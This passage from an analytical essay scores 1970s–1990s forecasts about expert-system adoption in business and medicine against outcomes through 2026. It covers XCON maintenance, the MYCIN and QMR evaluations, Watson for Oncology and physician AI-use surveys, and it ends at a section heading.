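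Harmon and his co-author King also predicted in 1985 that most "advanced" companies, their middle category between "cutting-edge" and "normal", would develop small systems and have them in daily use by 1990. *Small tailored expert systems for private companies*, which quotes the prediction, shared Harmon and King's view that managers could soon build such programs on their own desktop machines. The several thousand small systems Harmon reported suggest that the prediction about daily use was broadly right, although he was judging his own forecast and "most" is hard to check.

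The London research firm Ovum made the most specific forecast of this kind. In *Expert systems—the second wave*, Johnson, Hewett and colleagues (1988) admitted that the business had just been through "a terrible period". They argued that a first wave, driven by venture capital and expensive workstations, was giving way to a second wave of practical applications on ordinary computers. They forecast that the industry would grow by more than 30% a year "well into the 1990s", but that expert systems would enter mainstream computing gradually.

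Growth met the forecast in the first year. By Harmon's figures, American income from mid-sized, mainframe and Lisp-based tools rose 37%, from $54.5 million in 1988 to $74.5 million in 1989. Growth then slowed. Five years at the forecast 30% would have multiplied revenue by 1.3⁵, or 3.7, but the Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* reports only that AI vendors' revenue "more than doubled" between 1988 and 1993. If that means a factor between two and three, Ovum's forecast ratio was between 1.2 and 1.9. Most of the spending forecasts from the boom years were much less accurate. Ovum had the advantage of writing after a crash, when vendors' orders no longer made the market look stronger than it was.

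Ovum's best evidence came from banks. The firm contacted 29 banks at the leading edge of expert-system work in the United States and Europe, and found operational systems in 19. It studied 12 of those banks more closely, and at least seven had put their systems into operation within the previous year. The French bank Banque Hervet had cut the time to decide on a small-business loan from ten days to an hour and a half. Ovum also noticed that, as recently as mid-1987, systems described as operational were often still on trial. Any count from before 1988 that relied on companies' descriptions is therefore likely to be too high.

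### Many companies, few systems

The Commerce Department found that 70–80% of Fortune 500 companies used AI "to varying degrees" by 1993, which is impressively broad adoption. A 1983 forecast that most large American companies would use AI within ten years would have been right.

The phrase "to varying degrees" doesn't specify how much each company used AI, but the department's market estimate puts an upper limit on their average spending. If the Fortune 500 users, about 375 companies, had accounted for all of the $600 million that North America spent on AI that year, they would have spent an average of $1.6 million each. The real average was lower, because the Defense Department was by far the largest single user. The typical company spent even less than that average, since a handful of large corporations built most of the advanced commercial systems for themselves. A single system could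 still be valuable. For example, a Reuters program that sorted news stories into almost 700 categories saved the company more than $1.25 million in one year. But a company with one such program counts the same in the 70–80% figure as a company with hundreds of programs.

Surveys that asked about individual systems found small numbers. In Britain, *Expert systems in UK business* (d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins) updated a 1984 survey with visits to 14 organisations, chosen because they were likely to have interesting experience. It found that most large organisations now had an expert-systems team, but few of the teams had delivered much, and some famous names in the field had yet to put a single system into business use. In Japan, the newsletter Nikkei AI surveyed 160 companies and counted 332 systems, up from 250 a year earlier, according to an undated Tech Monitor report.

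| Companies | Working systems per company | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Du Pont, about 1987 | 70 or 200 | *Book Reviews*; Time |
| IBM, about 1987 | 50 | Time |
| Most experienced British companies | 8–12 | d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins |
| Next group of British companies | 2–5 | d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins |
| Japanese companies running or developing systems | 2.1 on average | Tech Monitor |

Du Pont's count is higher than everyone else's partly because it included smaller systems. A typical Du Pont system took about a month of one person's time, while a typical British one took between three months and two years. British companies might not have counted many of Du Pont's 200. The samples also over-represent enthusiasts, so an average company in either country would have had fewer systems than the table shows.

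D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins forecast that the number of operational systems in Britain "should, on a national basis, rise sharply within a year". Nobody seems to have kept a national count that would show whether it did. About a decade later, Coakes, Merchant and Lehaney (1997) surveyed British organisations for *The use of expert systems in business transformation* and found very little use of expert systems, and what they did find was often in routine roles. Either the sharp rise never came, or the number started so low that even a large percentage increase made little difference, or many of the systems had gone out of use by the time of the second survey.

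White (1989), in *Artificial Intelligence Markets*, reported an American telephone survey by the research firm INPUT of 40 hands-on users, most of them in finance. They had 43% of their applications in production and 57% still in development, but White added that there was more production "testing" than full production. If the 43% includes the testing, fewer than 22% of the applications were in full production. Over half of the production activity was on personal computers, and little was on mainframes.

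That last finding seems to conflict with Harmon's verdict that mainframe tools "triumphed" in 1989, but Harmon explains that companies that chose a mainframe tool bought one or a few mainframe copies, trained their staff on the PC version and put off the larger purchase until they had something to run. Tool sales therefore exceeded use, and the same was true of cheap tools. VP-Expert, the $249 shell, sold 60,000 copies, while Harmon could find only several thousand small to mid-sized systems from all vendors, so most of the copies were probably never used to build a working system.

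White's survey also found that in 95% of the sample, no end users built or modified expert systems, despite hopes that managers would write their own programs. The "knowledge engineers" were almost always programmers, and usually the same person wrote the rules, built the screens and dealt with the company's computing department. White called development by end users a "fiction". Du Pont's plan depended on spreading simple tools widely. If Du Pont resembled White's sample, which was mostly financial firms, the supply of willing programmers would have limited how quickly it could reach 2,000 systems.

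### What had become of the systems by 1992

A count at one date doesn't show whether the systems lasted. To find out, Gill took a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications, traced an important subset of the systems by telephone, and combined statistical analysis with what people said about them. Between 1987 and 1992, companies abandoned most of the systems or let them fall into disuse, while about a third continued to thrive.

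If systems disappear at a steady rate and a third survive after five years, about 80% survive each year (the fifth root of 1/3), and half are gone after a little over three years. These losses make a large difference to any forecast of the number in use. A company that builds 100 systems a year and never loses one has 1,000 after ten years. If it loses 20% a year, its stock levels off at 500, when it loses as many as it builds. To keep 2,000 systems going, Du Pont would have had to build 400 new ones every year, which is about 33 person-years at a month each. Du Pont could probably have staffed that. A company whose systems took two person-years each would have needed 800 person-years every year.

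The forecasts by Du Pont, IBM and Ovum don't include a rate at which systems fall out of use. With growth as fast as Du Pont expected, the omission makes little difference at first. Reaching 2,000 systems in three years takes about 2,100 new ones, rather than 1,800, once losses are counted. The error grows when the number of new systems stops rising, as happened at many companies around 1990.

The figure of a third could be too high or too low. A catalogue lists the systems companies are proud of, and abandoned systems are harder to trace by telephone because the people who knew them have moved on. Both would overstate survival. But if the catalogue included systems still on trial, as Ovum's experience in 1987 suggests it may have, some of the "abandoned" systems had never entered service, and the survival rate among those that had would be higher than a third.

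There is also no comparison group. Companies drop ordinary programs too, when a product ends or a new computer arrives. A one-third survival rate would be a modest weakness of expert systems if half of all business software from 1987 was out of use by 1992, but a serious one if 90% was still running. The survival rate is a good basis for correcting a count of expert systems, but without a figure for other software, it is a poor basis for comparing the two.

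Gill attributes the short life of many systems mainly to managerial factors, not to a failure to meet technical or economic objectives. Users did not accept the system, the company could not keep the developers, the handover from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities changed.

There are two reasons to be cautious about concluding that the programs worked and that better management would have saved them. First, the people who answered Gill's questions may have built or sponsored the systems, which would have given them an obvious reason to blame a reorganisation rather than their own rules. Second, managerial and technical causes overlap. If a company depends on one developer to change its rules, it has a staffing problem when that person leaves, partly because nobody else can follow the rules. Users may also reject an accurate system because they have to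 answer 40 questions to reach a conclusion they already knew.

Even on the optimist's reading, the forecasts look little better. A forecaster who tested the programs in 1987 and found that they met their objectives would have had no warning that most would be gone in five years. To predict survival, the forecaster would have needed to ask who would maintain the rules and whether the staff wanted the programs' advice.

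### Keeping XCON up to date

XCON, which configured computer orders at Digital Equipment, is the best-documented example of what maintaining an expert system involved. A customer's order might name a processor, some memory and a few disk drives. XCON worked out the complete specification, choosing from tens of thousands of possible parts. Digital turned to John McDermott after failing to do this with a conventional program. XCON went into service in 1981 and, according to Time, was for several years the only commercial expert system by which other companies could judge the technology.

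*Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year. At those rates, between 1,600 and 4,000 of the orders contained mistakes. The estimated saving is believable for a company selling minicomputers, since it comes to less than $1,900 an order if orders arrived evenly over the six calendar years, and less if the later years were busier.

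But XCON needed constant revision. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that it had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or about 12 every working day. (A year earlier, Bobrow and colleagues had put the total at about 3,500 rules. The difference may be partly growth and partly how the rules were counted.) A configuration program goes out of date whenever the product catalogue changes, and Digital's changed constantly.

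The size of Digital's maintenance staff can only be estimated. XCON's growth from 750 rules to 3,500 took more than 50 person-years, or about 55 new rules per person-year. At that rate, changing 3,100 rules a year would occupy 56 people. This is probably an overestimate, because the 50 person-years also included repairs to old rules, and editing a rule is usually quicker than writing a new one. Even 56 people, at an assumed $100,000 each with overheads, would have cost $5.6 million a year, less than a quarter of the reported saving. XCON was worth maintaining, which fits Gill's finding that economics was seldom the reason systems fell out of use.

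The changes were hard to make safely. In a small program like the pump adviser, a person can see which rules a new one will affect. With 6,200 rules, a new rule about a disk drive may apply at the wrong moment because an older rule about cabinets has just added a fact, and nobody remembers why the older rule was written that way. Soloway and colleagues found XCON's performance satisfactory but reported that it was becoming increasingly hard to change. In response, Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, and rewrote the system in it. This was expensive, and a company with a less valuable program would have had good reason to abandon it instead.

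Small systems could be easier to maintain. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins thought that updating the knowledge bases they saw was "far less onerous" than maintaining large programs in COBOL, the standard business language of the time. They also suspected that a large application had to be designed as one from the start rather than grown from a small one. If so, Du Pont's policy of building hundreds of tiny systems avoided XCON's problem. But Du Pont then relied on hundreds of people to keep their own rules current, and it had no central team like Digital's to take over when one of them changed jobs.

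### Absorption into ordinary software

Expert systems later became hard to count because they merged into ordinary software, as pessimists had forecast. According to Johnson and colleagues, sceptics in 1988 thought that conventional programming tools would absorb the technology as "little more than an optional extra facility", if it survived at all. Ovum disagreed and expected an industry that customers would value "for its distinctiveness". In *Book Reviews*, the reviewer who most liked *The Rise of the Expert Company* took a third view, that standalone systems would become part of larger business software as the field matured.

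Ovum was wrong on this point. By 1993, according to the Commerce Department, AI had "to an extent" lost its identity as a distinct product, and companies were increasingly embedding it in general-purpose packages. The term "expert system" also became less common. At the 2018 meeting of expert-system pioneers (Computer History Museum, 2020), the moderator asked whether anyone still used it. Brad Allen said there were still conferences but he had not been to them, and Reid Smith, who attended AI meetings, knew of none where it was still a topic.

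Defenders of the technology can argue that this shows its success. People bought the tax program Ask Dan, later called Tax Cut, to get a finished tax return, for example, and had no reason to care whether it was an expert system. If millions of people came to rely on such software, counts of "expert systems" missed the most successful part of the field, and the survey by Coakes and colleagues may have found little use because managers no longer recognised the software they used as expert systems.

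The argument is plausible, but if AI is defined loosely enough, no evidence could count against it. The Commerce Department credited 1960s AI research with spreadsheets, e-mail and spell-checkers, and by that definition almost every office in the world was using AI by 1993. Tax software is a borderline case because much of what it needs is in the tax code, which any programmer can look up, whereas an expert system applies knowledge taken from human experts. To decide whether Ask Dan was an expert system, we would need to know whether its rules captured an adviser's judgement, such as which deductions people tend to forget, and whether it kept those rules separate from the program that applied them.

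To help test the argument, researchers could trace working expert systems from the late 1980s forward, looking for their rules or developers in later products. Buchanan (1986) published a suitable starting list of about sixty systems in field test or routine use. Researchers could also find out how many customers switched on the rule-processing feature that came with some ordinary business packages. Finally, they would need a comparison with software whose makers had no involvement with expert systems. If rival tax programs gave equally good advice using conventional code, the expert-systems tradition contributed less than its defenders suppose.

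The best test would have been to ask companies in Gill's telephone survey what did the job after they stopped using the system. The system was absorbed if another program took over its rules, but it failed if staff went back to doing the work by hand. The causes that Gill reports mostly suggest failure. A company that had moved its rules into a larger package would be unlikely to explain the old system's disappearance by saying that users had rejected it or that the developers had left.

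Spending data support the same conclusion, at least for 1993. Of the $350 million that North America spent on expert systems in 1993, the Commerce Department attributed about $30 million, or 9%, to off-the-shelf systems and embedded components together. This somewhat understates absorption, because a feature included free in a database has no separate price. The share may well have risen a great deal over the following decade. But in the early 1990s, when most of the 1980s forecasts came due, companies still got most of their expert systems by building them or buying them from specialist vendors, and those are the systems the forecasters had in mind.

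## Forecasts of when doctors would use diagnostic programs

Forecasts for medicine are older than those for business. William Schwartz, a physician at Tufts University in Boston, published one of the first, *Medicine and the Computer*, in December 1970. Schwartz (1970) expected that by the year 2000 computers would have their main effect by augmenting the doctor's intellectual work and, in some cases, largely replacing it. A computer would take in the patient's history, examination findings and laboratory results, then suggest the most likely diagnoses and what to do about them. Doctors would have more time for the emotional side of care, and medical schools would attract students interested in the social sciences.

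Schwartz returned to the forecast 17 years later with two MIT computer scientists. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, reported that few programs, if any, were acting as consultants to physicians. They wrote that it "still seems possible" that programs able to assist doctors greatly would be available by 2000 if research continued, but they thought this highly unlikely to happen much sooner.

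The 1987 forecast kept the date from 1970 but weakened the claim, from computers changing how doctors worked to useful programs that "might" be available. Mullins's team would have excluded a forecast with that wording. The second half of the 1987 forecast, which ruled out an early arrival, was much more definite and turned out to be right.

IRD, the firm that forecast an $8 billion AI market, gave an earlier date. According to Laws, it said in 1983 that widespread medical use was about five years away, or around 1988. IRD seems to have considered this forecast cautious. One of its researchers suggested that better diagnosis might leave hospitals half-empty by showing that some operations were unnecessary, but did not expect that "anytime soon". In 1987, Schwartz and colleagues could find almost no programs in use as consultants. By 1990 some people writing about medicine in the year 2000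 had stopped predicting achievements and described only how hardware, software and communications were developing, so their forecasts cannot be scored.

When 2000 came, Szolovits telephoned Schwartz and teased him that basically none of his predictions had come true. Szolovits told this story in a 2021 talk, which the Amsterdam Economic Board summarises in *Data without pizza #3*. He also said that he had predicted in 1974 that comprehensive electronic medical records would arrive by 1983, and was "only wrong by 30 years". In *AI for the M.D.*, a review of Eric Topol's *Deep Medicine* for *Science*, Szolovits (2019) looked back at Schwartz's 1970 forecast and wrote that the dream was still mostly a dream. Topol's book expressed much the same hope, that machines would free doctors to spend time with patients.

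### Test results

The programs' early test results make the long delay look strange. The best-known test was of MYCIN, the Stanford program that advised doctors about infections, and is reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979). In an earlier evaluation by the same group, the judges knew which advice came from the computer, and the specialists disagreed about the right treatment. For this one, a physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult meningitis cases from hospital records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed drugs for every case from a written summary. The treatment each patient had received served as a tenth prescription.

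Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a program. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, versus an average of 55.5% for the five Stanford specialists and 62.5% for the best of them. A majority of the judges accepted MYCIN's treatment in seven of the ten cases, compared with an average of 4.4 for the Stanford specialists. MYCIN's prescriptions also covered every treatable organism, while the student's missed three.

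This was a careful test and a good result, but it supports only limited conclusions. MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was two ratings out of 80. Yu and colleagues' statistical test showed only that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, and the student's score of 30% may have been enough to produce that result. The judges also disagreed with one another. In one of the three cases that MYCIN "lost", four judges prescribed the same single drug as MYCIN and the other four wanted to add a second.

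A majority of the judges accepted the treatment given by the patients' own doctors in seven of the ten cases, as often as they accepted MYCIN's, and the doctors also never missed a treatable organism. The doctors achieved this by prescribing generously. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. A hospital that installed MYCIN might therefore have benefited by using fewer antibiotics, but these ten patients would have received effective treatment either way, so doctors had less reason to change their habits than one would infer from the headline score.

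Programs that tried to cover all of internal medicine did less well than MYCIN, which dealt with a few kinds of infection. *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner et al., 1994) tested Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR, all then on sale. Ten expert clinicians wrote up 105 difficult cases from real patients, and each program produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses for each case. Depending on the program, the list included the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases, and only 19% to 37% of the suggestions were relevant. On average, the programs suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses that the experts had thought reasonable, but they also added about two per case that the experts had not considered and agreed were relevant.

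*Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein, Wolf and colleagues, 1999) measured whether diagnostic programs help doctors. Between 1995 and 1998, 216 physicians and senior medical students each diagnosed nine difficult cases, first alone and then with either Iliad or QMR. The correct diagnosis was on the participants' own lists in 39.5% of cases before they used the program and 45.4% afterwards.

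About 12 of every 100 consultations added the right diagnosis to the list, and 6 removed it. The study had no control group that reconsidered the cases without the software, so the net gain of 6 may overstate the software's benefit. The timing makes this close to a direct test of what Schwartz and colleagues said in 1987. Just before 2000, a range of diagnostic programs was indeed available, and they helped physicians a little.

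The usual question, why programs that performed so well went unused, therefore fits MYCIN but not the broad programs. Those had real weaknesses, which Schwartz and colleagues had described years earlier. Programs that compared a patient with stored profiles of diseases could not follow an illness as it changed, or allow for earlier treatment or the way one disease alters the signs of another. In rule-based programs, new rules interfered with old ones, as they did in XCON. Newer programs that reasoned about causes were more promising but too slow to be practical on detailed cases. Hospitals could also tolerate a program's missed diagnoses less easily than a telephone company could tolerate missed faults.

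### Typing in the patient

Even a program with excellent judgement needed somebody to enter the patient's details. The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, dated June 1978, opens with instructions to answer each question and press RETURN, then explains which keys delete a character, a word or a whole line. Programs for general diagnosis were also difficult to use because each had its own vocabulary. In the 1994 comparison, the testers had to enter every case in the terms the program's developer had provided, and a doctor who thought of a symptom in other words would have had to find the developer's term for it.

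Tests tended to hide this burden. Yu and colleagues used summaries already compiled from the patients' charts, and they set no time limit for the human prescribers. They acknowledged that they had not studied whether practising doctors would accept the program, what it would cost or how the law would treat it.

If entering a case and reading the results took 15 minutes, which is an assumption, a hundred consultations would take 25 hours. At the rate Friedman and colleagues found, they would produce about six more correct diagnoses, or roughly one for every four hours of work. That might be a good use of time for a very sick patient whose illness has baffled everyone. But the study used difficult cases, and most patients are easier to diagnose. In an ordinary clinic, the doctor would usually learn nothing from the 15 minutes, and couldn't tell beforehand which patients the program would help.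 Students gained more from the programs than residents and senior physicians did, so the people with the most authority to bring a program into a hospital had less reason to use it.

Electronic records could have removed much of the typing, since a program connected to them could have fetched the laboratory results itself. If comprehensive records arrived in about 2013, 30 years later than Szolovits predicted, IRD's date for widespread medical use fell 25 years before the data were ready. Anupam Jena, a professor of health care policy at Harvard, says in Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026) that the spread of electronic records was slow and "only really occurred after government regulation". Forecasting when doctors would use diagnostic programs therefore also required forecasting changes in record-keeping, which few of the forecasters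 had any special reason to get right.

Without that connection, a consultation also interrupted the doctor's work. The doctor had to suspect that help was needed, leave the patient or the chart, go to a terminal and come back with a list. Yu and colleagues quote a maxim that one has to think of a disease to recognise it, and they saw it as an advantage of MYCIN that the program never leaves out a rare one. But a doctor who has not thought of a rare disease may feel sure of the diagnosis and see no reason to consult the program.

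The programs that did enter use avoided nearly all of this. Schwartz and colleagues name two applications, evaluating lung-function tests and interpreting electrophoresis, a laboratory method that separates the proteins in a blood sample. In both, an instrument supplies the data as numbers. In 1983, Helena Laboratories, a Texas company, was shipping an electrophoresis analyser with a built-in diagnostic program from Rutgers University. The laboratory ran the sample as usual and received the interpretation with the results, so nobody had to type in a medical history or decide to consult an expert system.

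These programs also had specialists as their readers. Pauker and Szolovits had argued in 1979 that highly trained specialists might be the easiest audience for medical software, because they want narrow advice and will notice when an answer is absurd. But even a completely successful interpreter of protein tests affects only a tiny part of medicine, so it gave little support to the forecast that computers would extend the physician's intellect in general. A forecaster in 1983 could have seen this difference, because the Helena analyser was on the market, while the "electronic consultant" that IRD imagined taking patients through an extensive series of tests was not.

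### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology was the most famous attempt of the 2010s to sell medical judgement as software. IBM developed it with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, whose specialists trained it on their own treatment preferences. Given a patient's details, the program sorted the possible treatments into those it recommended, those to consider and those to avoid. IBM promised that it would give any hospital the expertise of a leading cancer centre, and hospitals in India, Thailand, South Korea and the United States installed it.

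Most published evaluations measured how often the program agreed with local doctors. Somashekhar and colleagues reported in 2018 that in 93% of 638 breast-cancer cases at Manipal Hospitals in Bengaluru, India, a panel of cancer specialists chose a treatment that Watson either recommended or listed for consideration. But in a South Korean study of colon cancer, the patients' actual treatment matched Watson's first recommendation only about half the time, partly because the program reflected American practice and didn't account for what Korean insurance covered.

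Agreement with specialists is an awkward measure of a program like Watson. A program that agrees with a hospital's own specialists 93% of the time can improve at most 7% of their decisions. If it agrees only half the time, finding out who is right requires following patients for years. MYCIN's judges at least compared the program with several doctors without knowing which recommendations were the program's. A small hospital with no cancer specialists might have gained much more from Watson, but a comparison with an expert panel can't show that.

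The health news site STAT reported in 2018 that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations from the program, and that IBM had trained it on a small number of invented cases instead of real patients' records. A separate Watson project at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston cost about $62 million, according to a University of Texas audit, and never went into clinical use. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its health data business to an investment firm.

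Watson could read text, which MYCIN could not, and by then many hospitals had electronic records. The product still failed, even though these two old obstacles had shrunk. Its failure suggests that removing the need to type in patient data was necessary but not enough to make the advice worth having.

### What doctors use now

In his 2021 talk, Szolovits said that decision support based on machine learning was still rare outside imaging. He described tools for treatment decisions and for summarising patients' records as "very much experimental", and probably not good enough to rely on. He declined to give a new date for Schwartz's vision when asked. His description was fair at the time, but ChatGPT appeared less than a year later, and anyone who took his description as a guide to the next ten years would have been badly wrong.

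The American Medical Association (AMA) has surveyed doctors three times since then. In its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, which 1,692 physicians answered in January and early February 2026, 72% said they used at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023.

The report also gives a higher figure, 81%, which is more likely to reach a headline but includes another 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. AMA's *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI*, based on the previous survey, likewise gave 66% as the share of physicians using AI in 2024, but the later report splits that into 48% who used an application and 18% who were unsure. A forecaster who started from 66% would have overstated 2024 use by more than a third.

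For judging these old forecasts, how doctors use AI matters more than how many use it. In 2026, the most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Next were writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, at 30%, and summarising patients' charts, at 28%. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. IRD had described medical products ranging from "electronic encyclopedias" to "electronic consultants", and so far doctors use AI much more as an encyclopedia than as a consultant.

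Other surveys found different levels of use but also point to a rise. In 2025, the publisher Wolters Kluwer found that 38% of physicians used generative AI at work at least once a week and 43% never used it, according to eMarketer. *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains* (Hughes, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the share using AI daily or weekly was above 65% in a survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors. In November, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) described another Doximity survey in which more than half used it every day. Among primary care doctors, daily use rose from 45% in mid-2025 to 75% in late 2026, according to *Primary Care Doctors Daily AI Usage Hits 75 Percent* (Yesil, 2026), which apparently draws on a survey by Elation Health, a seller of records software. Companies that sell to doctors have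 an interest in high numbers, and people who answer surveys about AI may be keener on it than their colleagues.

Usage logs avoid some of these problems. Jena and colleagues' October 2026 study covered about 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who used OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinical questions from the medical literature. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, doubling roughly every 2.6 months. About 556,200 of the users were doctors, according to Newsroom America's *Study* (2026), which seems to report the same research. About 90% of users came back from one month to the next, according to a Swiss commentary, *OpenEvidence* (2026). Repeat use is better evidence of adoption than first-time sign-ups, since many copies of cheap expert-system shells sat unused in the 1980s.

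Diagnosis accounted for 13.9% of the 270 million questions in the study. That is about 37 million questions, or 40 per clinician over two and a half years. Schwartz would probably have recognised this as computers extending the physician's intellect, though it took a technology that nobody had in mind in 1970. The table scores the old forecasts against the earliest plausible date for success, when half of American doctors used some AI application in their practice. On the AMA's figures, that happened around 2025.

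| Forecast | Prediction | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz, 1970 | Computers extend the doctor's intellect by 2000 | Half of doctors using AI by about 2025 | 25 years late |
| Szolovits, 1974 | Comprehensive electronic records by 1983 | About 2013, by his own reckoning | 30 years late |
| IRD, 1983 | Widespread medical use by about 1988 | About 2025 | 37 years late |
| Schwartz and colleagues, 1987 | "Possible" by 2000 that programs will greatly assist doctors | Programs on sale, with a small benefit in tests | Too vague to score |
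| Schwartz and colleagues, 1987 | Highly unlikely much before 2000 | No such programs before 2000 | Right |

This scoring is generous, because it counts an application that drafts billing codes as AI use. If the forecasts meant help with diagnosis in most doctors' practices, neither had come true by early 2026, which made Schwartz's at least 26 years late and IRD's at least 38. On either reading, IRD's forecast missed by more, even though it was for a nearer date and IRD had 13 more years of evidence, including MYCIN's results. IRD seems to have taken success in the laboratory as a sign that doctors would soon use such programs in the clinic.

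Several of the old obstacles have largely gone. *OpenEvidence Assessment* describes a service that lets a doctor type a question in ordinary English and get an answer with references within seconds. The same service can transcribe a visit. Electronic records are now common, and much of the new software for primary care is built into them, so doctors no longer have to walk to another terminal to use it. According to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026), OpenEvidence's main product is free to licensed clinicians because drug and device companies pay to advertise on it. Doctors can therefore start using it before their hospital approves a purchase, though the advertisers get a place beside clinical advice.

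Checking the answers is still difficult. Researchers tested MYCIN in a blinded study, but it had almost no users. OpenEvidence has hundreds of thousands of users, but the October study didn't measure the accuracy of its answers or their effect on patients, and three of the study's authors worked for the company. Most published tests of such tools cover diagnosis and exam questions, while the largest group of real questions, 33.1%, is about treatment.

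Berner and colleagues concluded in 1994 that diagnostic programs suited physicians who could pick out the relevant suggestions and ignore the rest. This is hardest outside a doctor's own field, where many doctors now use AI. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of doctors' questions to OpenEvidence were outside their own field.

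## How much the systems were expected to decide alone

The number of people using a program doesn't show who makes the decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits described programs that supply facts, programs that criticise a doctor's plan and programs that act as consultants. Adding programs that act without anyone's approval gives a four-level scale, shown here for a doctor treating an infection.

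| Level | What the program does | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| Reference source | Lists the drugs that work against each kind of bacteria | Chooses a drug |
| Critic | Warns that the chosen drug is dangerous for this patient | Keeps or changes the choice |
| Adviser | Proposes a drug and a dose | Approves or rejects the proposal |
| Autonomous system | Sends the prescription to the pharmacy | Learns of it afterwards, if at all |

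This scale is coarser than the five-level one that Staufer and colleagues use for LLM agents, but it suits programs that answered one question at a time. It measures who decides, not how many people keep their jobs. NASA's NAVEX program, for example, monitored a navigation console during the space shuttle's return to Earth. According to a mid-1980s Computer Museum exhibit, it let one operator do the work of three, but NAVEX was only an adviser because that operator stayed in charge.

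### From extending doctors to replacing them

Schwartz forecast in 1970 that computers would augment doctors' intellectual work and, in some cases, largely replace it. A system that augments this work is at most an adviser, but one that largely replaces it is close to autonomous. Later summaries left out the prediction of replacement. Szolovits and Pauker's *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited* describes the article as a call to "augment human reasoning", and Schwartz's own 1987 article mentions only an extension of the physician's intellect. Scoring the forecast from these summaries would make it seem more modest than it was.

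In 1962, the television pioneer Vladimir Zworykin imagined a visit to the family doctor in 2012. Ackerman (2000), in *Electronics and Health Care Revisited*, explains that a central diagnostic computer would give Zworykin's doctor time to care for the whole patient. IRD's 1983 term "electronic consultants" implied an advisory role.

Vinod Khosla, a technology investor and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made the boldest forecast. In Khosla Ventures' *Do we Need Doctors or Algorithms?*, a January 2012 essay, he recalled saying flippantly that the best solution for health care was to get rid of doctors and let computers do the work. That August, he told a San Francisco audience that machines could replace 80% of doctors, according to Liu (2012), a primary care doctor who was there. But Citeline's *Machines Can Replace 80% Of What Doctors Do* reports a Washington speech in which he said machines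 could replace 80% of a typical doctor's functions.

These are very different predictions. If machines took over 80% of every doctor's work, a country could keep all its doctors and have them spend five times as long on the remaining 20%. In his slide deck *2030*, Khosla attached a date to the idea but called it an exercise in speculation. That date is still four years away.

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten. His forecast was about capability, but his advice made sense only if hospitals would soon need far fewer radiologists.

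The designers of expert systems usually promised less autonomy. The Computer Museum's exhibit defined an expert system as a program that can offer advice. It described a wind-shear warning program, developed with NASA's help, as a backup for air traffic controllers rather than a replacement. Designers had a practical reason to be modest, because their programs needed the cooperation of the people whose work they affected.

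The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that rule-based programs would never become experts. They divided how people learn a skill into five stages: novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. A novice driver changes gear at the speed the instructor recommended, while an expert senses when to shift. They argued that a knowledge engineer who asks experts for their rules therefore gets the sort of rules beginners follow, and a program built from them can be competent at best. The brothers allowed an exception for jobs like configuring computers, where even experienced people have to work out the answer step by step.

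### The retreat from the "Greek oracle"

Some developers of medical programs lowered their ambitions. Randolph Miller had worked on INTERNIST-1, a program for diagnosis across internal medicine. The project began in 1971, according to Miller (2009) in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*. A doctor entered the findings and waited for the program's diagnosis. Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, attributed doctors' lack of interest partly to this ambitious design.

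*Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* describes QMR, which replaced INTERNIST-1, as much more interactive and under the user's control. On the four-level scale, this was a move from adviser towards reference source and critic. Schwartz and colleagues had already seen value in such uses in 1987. INTERNIST-1's database gave a number for how often each disease produced a symptom that a textbook might just call "uncommon". The program's lists of possible diagnoses were too long to settle a case, but they could serve as checklists. Schwartz and colleagues also thought it far easier for a program to check a doctor's plan than to create one.

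Less ambitious programs spread further. Miller (1994) accepted in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* that no single diagnostic system was widely used, but called the usual complaint about this misleading because diagnostic systems of some kind, many of them simple, were by then everywhere.

Even the best diagnostic programs missed too many diagnoses in Berner and colleagues' test for hospitals to let them decide without a doctor. Ackerman gives a political explanation for their limited role, which is that the medical profession classed QMR and its competitors as "diagnostic assistants" because only a physician could make a diagnosis. That was surely a barrier, but the programs would probably have remained assistants without it.

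### What American Express let a program decide

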